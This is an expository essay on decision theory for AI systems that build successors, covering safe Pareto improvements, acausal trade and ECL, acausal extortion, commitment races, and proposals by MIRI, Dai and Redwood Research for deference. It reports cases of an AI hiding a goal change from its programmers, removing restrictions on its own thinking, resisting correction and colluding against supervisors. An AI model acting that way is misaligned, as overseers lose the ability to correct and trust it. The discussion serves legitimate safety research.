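People with insurance sometimes take more risks, and an AI system that expects renegotiation to soften a conflict might make larger demands. Suppose B can demand 50%, which A will accept, or 80%, which A will accept with probability *g*. Suppose also that the doomsday device is worth −100 to B and a fight without it is worth 20:

- demand 80% without renegotiation: *g* × 80 + (1 − *g*) × (−100), which is more than 50 if *g* is above 83%
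- demand 80% with renegotiation: *g* × 80 + (1 − *g*) × 20, which is more than 50 if *g* is above 50%

If B thinks there is a 60% chance that A will give in, B demands 50% without the scheme and 80% with it. If A refuses the 80% demand, they fight, whereas without the scheme they would have split evenly. A can foresee this, so it will agree to renegotiate only if it has some assurance about how B sets its demand.

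The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two forms of assurance. Under participation independence, B makes the same demand whether or not A takes part in renegotiation. Under foreknowledge independence, B makes the demand it would have made if it had known from the start that A would not take part. An AI system might demand 60% from everyone because it expects most rivals to renegotiate, when it would have demanded 50% from a rival it knew would refuse. That system meets the standard of participation independence but not the stronger standard of foreknowledge independence. Its higher demand makes a real conflict more likely when it meets a rival that refuses to renegotiate.

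It isn't settled which standard other agents would insist on. Foreknowledge independence would be much harder for a developer to guarantee, because it covers every earlier decision that the prospect of an SPI might have influenced.

### Choosing among rival schemes

Agents that all want an SPI may still disagree about which one to use. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting between their employers. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. Not meeting is worth nothing to either. If each assistant insists on its employer's favourite slot, the employers don't meet. All three slots are better for both employers than not meeting, so the assistants could have the same disagreement again when they renegotiate.

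In DiGiovanni and colleagues' partial solution, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead of a single one. The set can include a fallback that gives the other side no more than it would get from its least favourite efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no alternative would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Slots 1 and 2 are the efficient outcomes, and each employer gets at least 1 from either. The assistants can therefore fall back on slot 3, which gives each employer exactly 1. The first assistant can safely offer this because the second employer gains no more from slot 3 than from giving in and accepting slot 1.

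This guarantee can be weak. If A and B could each demand at most 80%, the worst efficient outcome for each would be a 20% share, so up to 60% of the total could still be wasted. If either could demand everything, the guarantee would ensure only that neither side ended up worse off than if it had surrendered completely. That would still rule out the doomsday device if both sides considered it worse than surrender. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that agents don't always have an incentive to agree on anything better than this minimum.

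The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that the method offers the fallback to any program that uses the same general method, however aggressively that program negotiates. A rival therefore has little to lose by pushing harder. Making the offer conditional on the rival's behaviour appears to solve the problem, but the Center has not yet confirmed this formally.

### The gap in the justification

Oesterheld has pointed out a more basic problem with the case for SPIs. Showing that an SPI is better for everyone than some default doesn't explain why each party would choose it over every other possible commitment. In the earlier example, a surrogate goal reduces Bob's average loss from $680 to $200, which is a good reason to prefer it to his original instructions. But if he could convince Alice that his agent would never give in, she wouldn't threaten it and he would lose nothing. Alice could in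 turn commit to ignoring surrogate goals.

One response is to look for an improvement that works with any strategy, not just a particular default, which is what renegotiation is meant to do. An agent that decides never to give in can add a renegotiation clause, and so can an agent that makes large demands. Whether either would want to depends on the assumptions about punishment discussed above.

Another response is for Bob to decide first whether to adopt the surrogate goal, and only then consider other commitments, such as refusing to give in. The order is again crucial. A successor that inherited a fixed bargaining policy could not separate the decisions this way, because its maker had already made one of them.

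### Testing models for unwise commitments

In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, including when a user specifically asks for such a commitment. The tests will also check whether models suggest an SPI when one is clearly advisable, and whether they look for relevant information before a high-stakes decision when they have the time and tools. Others will cover misunderstandings of SPIs and overconfidence about questions that experts still dispute.

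The Center intends to start with ordinary conversations and then move on to negotiations in which models delegate to other agents. It expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and doesn't know how well the results will apply to future systems. Its researchers' informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material.

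Published experiments so far address related questions. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether models could carry out a surrogate goal someone else had chosen for them, not whether they would avoid a commitment that made such a goal impossible. In November 2026, Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their new schemes on randomly generated games, without language models. Neither experiment shows how often a model working as an AI researcher would bind its successor too early.

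Attempts to correct such behaviour could also backfire. A model that had learned to be wary of all commitments might delay those that make an SPI possible, and a surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitment. The Center therefore plans to focus on clear mistakes, such as rejecting an SPI because of a misunderstanding about the other side's incentives, and to leave models' general bargaining style alone. It also proposes inexpensive measures, such as giving models good material about SPIs during training or in their instructions. But a model that learned to expect less harm from failed bargaining could demand more, so developers would need to compare its demands before and after these measures.

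## A successor built to trade with agents it cannot contact

The bargainers in the previous two sections could read each other's programs or would eventually meet. Some decision theorists think that agents can also benefit one another when they can never communicate, for instance because they live too far apart for light to travel between them. This is called acausal trade, and each agent acts on a prediction of the other. An AI researcher who accepted the idea might build a successor that spends resources on strangers' goals without ever learning whether anyone reciprocated.

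### How much correlation a trade needs

Suppose that cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives the other party 2. This gives the same payoffs as the twin prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Call the probability that the other party cooperates *c* if the agent cooperates, and *d* if the agent defects. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) compares:

- cooperate: 2*c* − 1
- defect: 2*d*

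Cooperating is better when *c* − *d* is greater than one half, meaning that the agent's own cooperation raises the probability of the other's by more than 50 percentage points. If the other agent is an exact copy, that probability rises from 0% to 100%. If the other agent is not an exact copy and cooperates 70% of the time when the agent does and 30% when it doesn't, cooperating is worth 0.4 and defecting 0.6, so the agent defects. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) defects in every case.

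Such a gap can arise because the two agents reason alike, or because the other party has a good model of the agent and cooperates only with those it expects to cooperate. People who discuss acausal trade usually mean the second mechanism, which is harder to use. Each side has to predict a decision that depends on a prediction of its own decision, and so on without end. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) notes that programs with access to each other's source code can sometimes avoid this regress. Agents that rely on similarity don't face it, because neither has to model the other in detail. Oesterheld therefore thinks that people could use similarity today, whereas mutual prediction mostly comes up in discussions of superintelligent AI.

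### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

More players make cooperation easier to justify. In a game adapted from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, 20 people who think in similar ways get the same letter. Each can either add $2 to every other player's winnings or add $5 to their own. If everyone cooperates, each gets $38, and if everyone defects, each gets $5. A player who cooperates gives up $5, so cooperating is only worthwhile if it raises the probability that each of the other 19 cooperates by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. When Hofstadter tried a version on his friends and colleagues, 14 of the 20 defected.

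Oesterheld's proposal, now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), extends the game to the whole universe. Many cosmologists think the universe is far larger than the part we can observe, and possibly infinite. It would then contain enormous numbers of agents, some of whom reason much as we do but want different things. The argument can work even if the correlation with any one of them is tiny. If an agent's cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion others cooperates by one percentage point, it can expect 10 million more cooperators. That number is the same even if the billion are only 0.01% of all agents and the rest ignore the idea.

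Oesterheld gives the example of an agent that cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. It can reduce suffering slightly, which is worth 1 to it, or help create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere with other goals. Far away, an agent that cares about art lives in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of suffering that it could easily relieve. If the two agents reason alike, each can take its own generosity as evidence that the other is generous too.

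Suppose all the agents' choices are perfectly correlated. Each can produce *b* for its own goals, or *g* for each of *k* others picked at random. If all of them help, each is helped *k* times on average, so it gets *k* × *g*. Helping is better whenever *k* × *g* is greater than *b*, which means the agent gives its own goals no priority. It should even help agents that could never help it in return, because its choice is evidence of what agents that can help it will do.

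### What an AI researcher would build in

A researcher persuaded by the case for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) could write the goals of distant cooperators into the successor. The successor would identify such agents in its model of the world, work out what they value and pursue a weighted combination of those values. Alternatively, the researcher could give the successor a decision theory that favours ECL and let it reach its own conclusions. Oesterheld prefers the second method. If ECL turned out not to work, an AI that cared directly about alien values would be much worse than one that cared about ours. An AI that cooperated only because it expected a return could correct its maker's mistakes, and could stop cooperating if it discovered that no other agents existed.

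The first method is also harder to undo. A successor that values the goals of distant agents for their own sake would go on valuing them after learning that the correlation was zero, and would resist losing them as it would any other goal.

But even the second kind of successor would be unlikely to discover a mistake. Suppose that it serves a society that cares mostly about happiness, and that it spends 10% of its resources on fostering deep relationships because it expects some distant society to value these and to promote happiness in exchange. Neither the successor nor its makers could observe any happiness promoted in return, so their evidence would look the same whether or not the trade was real. A local experiment wouldn't settle the matter either because, as Oesterheld concedes, supporters of each decision theory could interpret the result in their own favour. Better arguments or better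 cosmology could still change the successor's mind, but it would never see a disappointing result that prompted it to look for them.

ECL also gives an agent a reason to commit early. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who predicts people's replies to Hofstadter's letter almost perfectly, and tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice is no longer evidence about theirs, so the player defects. The others hear much the same and defect too. The players would have done better to commit to cooperating before they heard the predictions. A successor that studied distant civilisations would face the same problem, because the more it knew about their choices, the less evidence its own choice would provide. It would therefore want to bind itself while it knew very little, when it would be most likely to misjudge the correlation.

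### When the estimate of correlation is wrong

Nguyen and Aldred, in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, give a model that shows how much depends on the estimate. There are a million agents, 10,000 of which share the agent's goals. Each can take $1 for its own goals or produce $3 that goes equally towards everyone's, so that 3 cents of it serves the agent's goals. The agent's choice makes each agent with the same goals 0.2 percentage points more likely to do likewise, and each agent with different goals 0.1 points more likely:

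- defect: $1 + 9,999 × 0.002 × $1 ≈ $21
- cooperate: 990,000 × 0.001 × $0.03 ≈ $29.70, plus about 60 cents from the agent itself and those who share its goals ≈ $30

Cooperating brings more money here. But if the second influence were 0.06 points instead of 0.1, cooperating would bring only about $18. If both influences were halved, cooperating would still bring more, about $15 compared with $11. The result therefore depends mainly on the ratio between an agent's influence on those who share its goals and its influence on those who don't. Nguyen and Aldred call the size of this ratio "highly contested", though Nguyen believes it favours cooperation.

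The number of potential partners with other goals matters too. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers two types of agent that can each invest in their own goals or in the other type's. Each goal has diminishing returns, so that, for example, four times the resources produce only twice the value. In that case the gains from trade fall roughly with the square of the probability that another agent is of the other type. The table shows what happens if both types follow the same rule:

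| Share of agents of the other type | Best share to give away | Gain from giving the best share | Result of giving half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | +41% | +41% |
| 25% | 10% | +5% | −6% |
| 10% | 1.2% | +0.6% | −21% |

A successor that gave away half its resources when only one agent in ten was of the other type would lose about a fifth of what it could have had, even if every partner kept the bargain. It could have gained at most 0.6%. The gains remain larger if returns diminish faster, as when each doubling of resources adds the same value.

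Current language models don't estimate such correlations reliably. When Kundu and colleagues told models that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated anyway. Models that did get a score often read it as the chance that the partner would make the same choice. Most of these assumed that a partner that didn't make the same choice would defect, though a few assumed that it would do the opposite of whatever they did.

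With the payoffs at the start of this section, the assumption about what a non-matching partner does can determine whether the agent should cooperate. Suppose the score is 60%. If a non-matching partner always defects, cooperating raises the probability that the partner cooperates from 0% to 60%, and the trade is worthwhile. If a non-matching partner does the opposite of what the agent does, cooperating raises that probability only from 40% to 60%, and the agent should defect.

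A successor could also get the correlation right but choose the wrong compromise. Oesterheld suggests putting everyone's goals on a common scale and adding them up. Treutlein objects that this can leave some agents worse off than if nobody had cooperated, and prefers the Nash bargaining solution. But that solution can be unstable, because a subgroup may do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating among themselves. Distant agents can't discuss which rule to use, so a successor with a fixed rule would be relying on the others to have chosen the same one.

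### Threats that exist only as predictions

An AI system that thinks about distant agents may predict that one of them is threatening it. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* describes an AI that works out what a superintelligence devoted to making paperclips would do, and concludes that something terrible will happen unless it adopts the same goal and hides the change from its programmers. The AI has received no message, and the superintelligence may not exist. But if the AI gives in, its goals actually change, and it then has a reason to prevent anyone from changing them back.

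Arbital lists three further dangers. A distant superintelligence might simulate the AI so often that the AI concludes it is probably in one of the simulations, and that what happens to it depends on what the simulator wants. The AI's model of a hostile mind might become detailed enough to act as one and take control of the AI from the inside. A detailed model of an alien civilisation might contain beings who can suffer.

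The usual reply to the threat of punishment is that a future agent gains nothing by following through, because doing so only uses up resources. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky making this point in 2014 about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it. The essay expresses confidence that such threats don't work on humans.

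A known policy of refusal protects an AI from threats, just as it would protect Bob's agent from Alice. Threatening an agent that never thinks about the distant threatener is pointless, because that agent can't give in. But this reasoning is weaker for a successor that might give in, or that faces an agent bound in advance to carry out its threats. A superintelligence could also predict the successor much better than anyone can predict a person.

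Sceptics also ask why one imaginary agent should count for more than countless others with different demands. If an agent that punishes refusal is no more likely than one that punishes giving in, the two threats cancel out. This argument works well for an AI that knows almost nothing about which distant agents exist. It would be weaker for a successor designed for ECL, which would try to learn which goals are common among distant agents so that it could serve them.

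### Simulating another agent for too long

Wei Dai worries that an AI could weaken its own bargaining position by simulating another agent for too long, because this gives the other agent a reason to commit to accepting only a deal that favours itself.

Suppose a successor wants to share some gain with a distant agent, B, and simulates B's reasoning to find out what B would accept. After a simulated hour B is still undecided, and the successor could settle on an even split. Instead it lets the simulation run for a simulated year, to be sure of seeing B's final demand. B foresees this and reasons that anyone who sees a fixed demand for 60% will take the remaining 40% rather than nothing, so it commits to demanding 60%. The simulated B does the same, and the successor accepts 40%. If B had known that the successor would stop after an hour, it would have gained nothing by committing later than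 that.

Deleting the simulation afterwards wouldn't help, because B committed itself based on a prediction that the successor would look. The successor could have protected itself by resolving beforehand to refuse any demand above half, but that is also an early commitment, and B might have made an incompatible one. The danger also depends on B being able to predict how long the successor would keep simulating it. That is difficult for agents who have never been in contact, and it is more likely to be possible between two superintelligences than between a superintelligence and an early AI system.

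Dai thinks mistakes like this are a more serious risk than an AI settling on CDT. A successor with a sensible decision theory could still make one just by being thorough.

### Advice not to think about distant superintelligences

Arbital recommends designing the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about aliens. No known task for a limited AI requires it to. The restriction would take some effort to impose, because a capable AI would naturally consider the subject, for example when asking why we have found no sign of other civilisations. The designers would have to keep the AI from considering the question and remove its incentive to return to it.

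One commenter finds the danger of a simulated hostile mind "really unconcerning". The commenter argues that an AI with enough computing power to simulate one would probably already be thinking about how to think. The important question would then be whether it could judge its own weaknesses, a problem that developers have to solve anyway. The commenter also fears that such worries make AI safety researchers look crazy. The respondent agrees that the subject is a poor way to persuade doubters, but describes a case that the objection doesn't cover, in which an AI with great computing power deliberately uses only part of it, while a smaller hostile mind simulated inside it observes no such limit.

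*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that the restriction would not last. In its example, an AI reads a science fiction story about an intruder who may be signalling from outside Earth, and notices that it can't think clearly about distant superintelligences. Its makers probably added this block to protect it, but a hostile superintelligence that had already taken control of it would want the same block. The AI feels it must rule this out, so it removes the block. The essay recommends making the AI robust against such manipulation instead, but acknowledges that it has no method for doing so.

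The story is one invented case, and it assumes an AI that can find and remove restrictions on its own thinking. An AI without that ability would keep the restriction. The story applies better to an AI that builds successors, because that AI would have to decide whether to pass on a restriction whose purpose it could not examine.

The advice conflicts with acausal trade based on detailed prediction, but much less with ECL. A successor could leave some resources uncommitted, or avoid needlessly destroying things that many agents would value, without modelling any particular agent. Postponing the rest would lose some of the opportunity to cooperate if that opportunity shrinks as the successor learns more.

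### What an uncooperative successor might lose

Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen write in their funding proposal that an AI system that shares our goals could lose all of humanity's resources by handling acausal interactions poorly, or multiply the value that humanity creates by handling them well. A cooperative AI might benefit distant civilisations whose values partly overlap with ours, even if it didn't share our goals.

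The proposal offers no calculation for either claim. The warning about losses rests largely on the argument that a clever seller can extract money from a CDT agent, which is extended from a few dollars to everything the AI controls. To cause a loss that large, someone would have to predict the AI well and keep making it offers, and the AI would have to keep accepting them. A distant exploiter would also have to want something the AI could do here, since nothing can be sent to it.

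The hope of multiplying value rests on ECL, and the available figures are personal judgements. Oesterheld has guessed that acting on ECL is worth about as much to his own values as having 1.5 to 5 times the resources. Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, tentatively suggests that cooperating with distant evolved aliens would make us care 1.5 to 10 times as much about such interventions. Finnveden doesn't estimate how much we would care about them without this cooperation, so the multiplier doesn't show that they are important.

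Some philosophers also defend following EDT with a wager. If EDT is right, an agent's choices matter through all the agents that resemble it, so far more is at stake than if CDT is right. Someone who thinks EDT has only a 5% chance of being correct might therefore follow it anyway. Critics compare this to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet in exchange for an absurdly large and unlikely reward. Oesterheld answers that ECL involves many small chances instead of one. Someone who draws enough balls from a huge box, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, will almost certainly draw some blue ones. This answer works if the correlations with different agents are largely independent, but not if they all depend on a single question, as they would for someone whose only doubt was whether EDT is correct.

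### Doubts about correlation, precision and priority

Oesterheld argues that agents with very different goals can follow the same decision theory, so their decisions about whether to cooperate could be linked. He is responding to the objection that an agent's decisions might correlate only with those of its near copies, which would share its goals and have nothing to trade. He also considers agents that would be less likely to cooperate if we did. He expects few of them, because learning that one agent cooperates should normally make us expect more cooperation from others.

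A harder problem is that distant agents don't face the same choice. In Hofstadter's game everybody picks between the same two options, but a human laboratory and an alien superintelligence have different powers, and neither has an option labelled "cooperate". Nguyen and Aldred suggest that agents describe their choices more abstractly. If A can help only B, B can help only C and C can help only A, all three face the same question when each asks whether to give or to keep. Similarly, an agent could decide whether to adopt a general policy of benefiting others who practise ECL. This is plausible for agents that frame the question in the same way, but whether they do is uncertain. Unpublished work argues that the differences between agents' options are severe enough to make ECL irrelevant.

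The theories are also imprecise. Functional decision theory (FDT) has no agreed account of how strongly an agent is linked to another that runs a similar but not identical procedure, so it isn't clear that an FDT successor would practise ECL. Treutlein notes that nobody has settled what to assume agents will do if they don't cooperate. If each agent's default is whatever would strengthen its bargaining position, the resulting compromise can leave some of them worse off than no compromise would. Supporters reply that such uncertainty lowers ECL's expected value but doesn't eliminate it. That may justify more research, but it is a poor reason to fix a particular version in a successor.

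ECL also matters only to agents that care about what happens far away. A reader of *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* raised this point, and the response was that ECL would indeed have much less bearing on what to do without such concern.

Other critics accept the theory but question its urgency. One calls acausal threats an exotic failure mode, much less pressing than AI agents staging a takeover, and expects that a self-modifying AI could solve the problem before anyone extorted it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen answer that an AI may keep whatever decision theory it starts with, so waiting for a more intelligent AI may not help. They have the better argument if early systems fix the decision theories of later ones. Until there is evidence of that, preventing a takeover is more urgent, because people who lost control of their AI systems would probably also lose the chance to correct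 those systems' decision theories.

Work on ECL could even make that harder. Treutlein notes that promoting it might increase other risks from advanced AI. AI systems that cooperate without communicating might also cooperate against their supervisors. The Center on Long-Term Risk, whose predecessor published Oesterheld's paper, states in its *Overview* that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities. Thomas Larsen, who helped fund the proposal by Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen, thought the work was somewhat likely to achieve nothing and was unsure whether progress would do good or harm. He supported it because he wanted some people working on the problem and trusted these three to weigh the risks.

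## Proposals for who should settle the decision theory of future AI systems

Models can lean towards a particular decision theory even if the laboratory that trained them never thought about the subject, as the experiment on Kimi showed. Researchers have suggested four ways to approach the question deliberately. People could solve decision theory before building powerful AI, or limit the first powerful AI to a task so narrow that its decision theory hardly matters. They could also build an AI that is good at philosophy and let it find the answer, or hand most of the work to AI systems while keeping the power to change course later.

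### Solving decision theory first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, treated decision theory as an important part of building a safe AI. Its researchers imagined a "seed" AI that would improve itself until it was superintelligent. Wei Dai describes their worry that this could end in catastrophe if people hadn't fully solved decision theory first. The AI might give in to acausal threats, do badly in commitment races or be unable to cooperate with other AIs.

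The researchers also expected the seed AI to start with many flawed parts, then find and replace them. Decision theory looked like an exception because an agent tends to judge a replacement theory by the one it already has.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI describes the aim differently. He says the research was mainly meant to clear up a basic confusion about how decision-making works, not to prevent somebody from building causal decision theory (CDT) into an AI by mistake. CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT) both give strange advice in some cases, which suggested to MIRI that this confusion existed. Resolving it would help explain how powerful AI systems pursue goals in general. Bensinger adds that MIRI doesn't mind if an AI reasons correctly without being designed to, provided that the AI is safe and people can still see the properties that make it safe. On his account, partial progress is useful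 even though a plan to install the correct theory would need a finished one.

The best argument for doing the research first comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who compares it to programming. He argues that people who write the most sophisticated program they can are not clever enough to debug it, so they should understand the theory one step beyond the one they use. A programmer might sensibly choose the sorting method mergesort because she finds it easier to debug than quicksort. Yudkowsky would trust her choice much more if she understood both than if mergesort were the best she could grasp. Similarly, developers who understood logical decision theory (LDT) could build a simpler CDT system and know what they had to stop it from thinking about.

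The main weakness of the proposal is that it may take too long. Dai asks how likely people are to solve all the relevant problems before AI takes off, given how slowly the field moves. Newcomb's problem has divided philosophers for 57 years, and functional decision theory (FDT) still lacks a method for one of its basic steps. One defender of MIRI's early research thinks it was worth a sizeable investment fifteen years ago because the answer might have been simple, but no longer expects quick breakthroughs.

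People also disagree about whether there is a single answer. One sceptic thinks a decision theory is more like a set of values than a factual belief. CDT and EDT agents would modify themselves into different kinds of agent, so the sceptic sees no reason to expect all intelligent beings to converge on the same decision theory. The reply is that factual beliefs don't always converge either. No evidence will persuade someone of a possibility they give zero probability, yet reasoners with different starting beliefs still agree about a great deal. Decision theories might likewise fall into a few families, with nearly all real minds in the same one.

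If the sceptic is right, people can't discover the correct decision theory and will have to choose one, much as they choose an AI's goals. More research would still help them see what they were choosing.

### Limiting the first AI to a bounded task

In a 2018 discussion, Michael Cohen estimated a greater than 99% chance that an aligned, superintelligent CDT agent would turn out well for humanity. He suggested moving researchers from decision theory to problems that seemed more likely to matter. Yudkowsky disagreed about a superintelligent CDT agent, but thought developers might get away with using CDT in the first advanced AI.

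In his view, that AI's one limited job should be to stop the world from being destroyed by an unaligned AI that somebody else builds three months later. It could follow CDT under the limits mentioned earlier. It would think only about things close at hand, wouldn't be superintelligent in every field and couldn't freely modify itself, so it would stay that way.

Yudkowsky would not use causal decision theory for anything more ambitious, such as an AI that works out what a wiser humanity would want and then brings it about.

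Under this proposal, developers wouldn't have to take sides in a dispute that philosophers haven't settled. They would only have to check that the AI stays within its limits. An error in its decision theory would also do less damage, because an AI that never modifies itself or builds a successor can't pass the error on.

An AI system that designs its successors, however, does almost exactly what the ban on self-modification is meant to prevent. Even if it never changes its own code, it determines how the next system will make decisions. A company could let the model write code and run experiments while people kept control of, say, how successors are scored in practice negotiations. To divide the work correctly, the company would need to know which technical choices affect a successor's decision theory. Yudkowsky similarly says that developers should study LDT before they build even a limited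 CDT system, because they can use the theory to work out which restrictions the system needs.

The limited AI also only gives humanity more time. Cohen argued that this is not enough, since humanity is safe only if nothing that could challenge the AI is ever built. But controlling all future AI development is a task with no obvious end, and an AI doing it would probably have to think far beyond its immediate surroundings.

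### Leaving the question to an AI that does philosophy

Dai thinks the best route to the correct decision theory is an AI that can reason competently about philosophy and is motivated to follow its conclusions. Such an AI would weigh the arguments for a new theory, as a human philosopher does, and switch if they convinced it, rather than use its current theory to decide whether to switch. Dai even says it seems dangerous to spend superhuman amounts of computation on anything except philosophy, at least until the philosophical work gives reason to do something else.

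His reason is that any decision theory people devise could have a flaw. An AI using it might negotiate badly, or commit too slowly or clumsily, and other agents could take advantage. An AI that kept looking for such flaws could repair them, including ones its makers didn't know about. If this worked, it would remove the main reason to expect errors in decision theory to last, which is that an agent judging its decision theory by that same theory will approve of it.

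#### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of plan in 2012, when he was sceptical of any proposal to have an AI answer a philosophical question that its makers couldn't answer themselves. He accepted that it was possible in principle, but thought nobody could reliably claim to know that a particular computation would give the right answer. His example was someone who claimed to have a program that would solve the problem of free will in a thousand years of processor time. He argued that philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows which method gives the right answer, whereas with an enormous sum everyone knows the method and only lacks the computing power. Anyone who knew the right method for a philosophical problem could probably find the answer with little computing power.

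Dai has argued for the opposite view. The dispute is about whether people can build a system that does philosophy well when they can't explain how to do it themselves. Human philosophers make some progress without agreeing on their method. Current models also learn from examples instead of following steps a programmer wrote. As Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, developers wouldn't necessarily need to do a lot of physics themselves to create an AI that can do physics research. So the objection is weaker against a trained model than against a program that someone has to write line by line.

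A physicist can test an AI's theory with an experiment, but nobody has an equivalent test for a decision theory, so the AI's makers would still have to judge whether its method was good.

Dai was asked how to specify philosophy precisely enough to trust an AI with it after people have lost control. He conceded that we are really far from understanding what doing philosophy consists of. The only exceptions he sees are indirect methods that pass the problem to simulated humans, such as having the AI predict what people would conclude if they had plenty of time and resources.

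#### Errors that look like good philosophy

Dai also regards bad philosophy by an AI as a serious risk. He mainly expects mistakes subtler than settling on CDT or Son-of-CDT, such as simulating a rival for too long or failing to find a way out of commitment races. People would find these hard to spot because the reasoning would look competent and because by then they would be relying on the AI for this kind of judgement.

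In the most ambitious version of the proposal, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that revise their values through reflection. The AIs should first show that they are aligned, coherent and good at philosophy. They should also sometimes hold moral views that people don't, and be willing to change their values when they meet new evidence. One could test their philosophical ability by asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans.

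The essay is about ethics, and its tests would transfer only partly to decision theory. A willingness to change one's mind is easy to demonstrate, but it doesn't show that the changes are improvements. The requirement that nothing be locked in also raises a particular problem for decision theory, because some of the field's open questions are about when an agent *should* bind itself. An AI that never bound itself would lose the benefits of promises and of refusing threats.

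### Deference with options kept open

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, sets out a plan for people who are short of time. Redwood would prefer a slower transition, but if slowing down is impossible, it thinks the best available strategy is deference, in which AI systems do nearly all the work, including dealing with outside dangers such as other AI projects.

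Redwood would hand over to AIs roughly as capable as top human experts and no more, because smarter ones are harder to align and more likely to be scheming. Even these might work more than 30 times as fast as people. They would remain corrigible, meaning they would obey some official group of people, be honest with it, and let it change their instructions or shut them down. People would still make the long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with the resources of space.

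#### The Basin of Good Deference

The plan relies on what Redwood Research calls the "Basin of Good Deference". The hope is that if the first AI is aligned, wise and competent enough, it will make its successor more so, and that successor will improve the next, much as a ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. Developers would then not need to get everything right at the start, as long as the first AI was good enough to begin this process.

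In an older version of the idea, which applies only to corrigibility, an AI that accepts correction will help people make it even easier to correct. Redwood thinks that isn't enough, because an obedient AI could still make a catastrophically bad decision. Its judgement has to improve too, probably faster than it would if developers only tried to make each model more capable.

This is the most practical of the four proposals, because nobody has to settle decision theory before the work starts, and people keep a way to intervene. Redwood tentatively gives the AIs a better than 90% chance of managing the risks if they have a good starting point and about a month's lead over outside dangers. It is much less sure about the basin itself. It is fairly confident that something of the kind exists, but says nobody knows exactly how it works or how hard it is to enter.

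Redwood lists hasty and incorrect commitments and mishandled acausal trade among the catastrophes that AIs could cause without seizing power. It wants the AIs to think about decision theory "in a reasonable way", though it says it isn't sure what this would look like. It recommends checking their views directly before handing over to them.

#### Would the error be corrected or copied?

The basin works best for faults that both the AI and its overseers would recognise as faults. For example, tests can reveal that a successor lies more often than its predecessor, and everyone agrees that this is worse. A decision theory is different because the AI may use it to judge whether a change is an improvement. A CDT system that sincerely tried to make its successor wiser could give it Son-of-CDT and report an improvement.

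Corrigibility would help, since a corrigible AI would accept a better decision theory if people gave it one. But people would still have to notice that something was wrong and work out which theory to give it.

A simple calculation shows what else matters. Suppose that ten generations of AI each review the decision theory they have inherited, and that each review has a 20% chance of finding a particular error:

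- if the reviews are independent, the error survives all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%
- if the reviewers reason so similarly that they all find it or all miss it, the error survives with probability 80%

Successive models from one company will probably be closer to the second case, since each helps to train the next. Redwood Research suggests combining AIs that reason in different ways, which would help to the extent that they differ. Models from different companies might not differ enough on decision theory. All seven models in the informal survey described earlier took one box in Newcomb's problem.

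Even if the error is corrected, the correction may come too late. With independent reviews, the error still has a 51% chance of lasting through the first three generations, and replacing the theory in the fourth won't undo a commitment that the third has made to a rival. To keep options open, the early generations therefore need to put off binding decisions as well as stay open to correction.

One suggestion is to make AIs "decision-theoretically corrigible", meaning that they would avoid actions that depend on a decision theory people might reject after careful thought, and would help people think the subject through. This would work well for acausal trade, where an AI could wait before spending resources on distant strangers. It would be less useful when every option depends on some theory. In Newcomb's problem an agent must take one box or two, and when a blackmailer demands payment by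 midnight, doing nothing amounts to refusing. The person who suggested this has no opinion on whether it is more promising for decision theories than for values.

Redwood Research also describes partial deference, in which people keep doing tasks that AIs aren't yet good enough to take over. It gives strategic decisions as an example, and decision theory could be another. This would have little downside as long as such questions were rare and people could recognise them.

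In their Manifund proposal, Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen warn that companies might train models towards CDT to make them easier to control. They think companies could do this safely, for example by training only particular models this way, but don't expect them to take the necessary care by default. They want people and AIs to be able to reflect carefully on decision theory later, before anyone has locked in a naive view. That doesn't conflict with deference, since it would give the AIs a better starting point.

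### Can AI do research that has no answer key?

Dai's proposal and Redwood's both need AI that does good work on questions whose answers nobody can look up. Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. They judge "number-go-up" work by whether a measurement has improved, and normal science by experiments and mathematical proof. They can evaluate conceptual research, which includes philosophy, only by thinking and arguing about it, and their record of reaching agreement there is much weaker. Parts of decision theory are mathematics, but choosing between theories is conceptual research.

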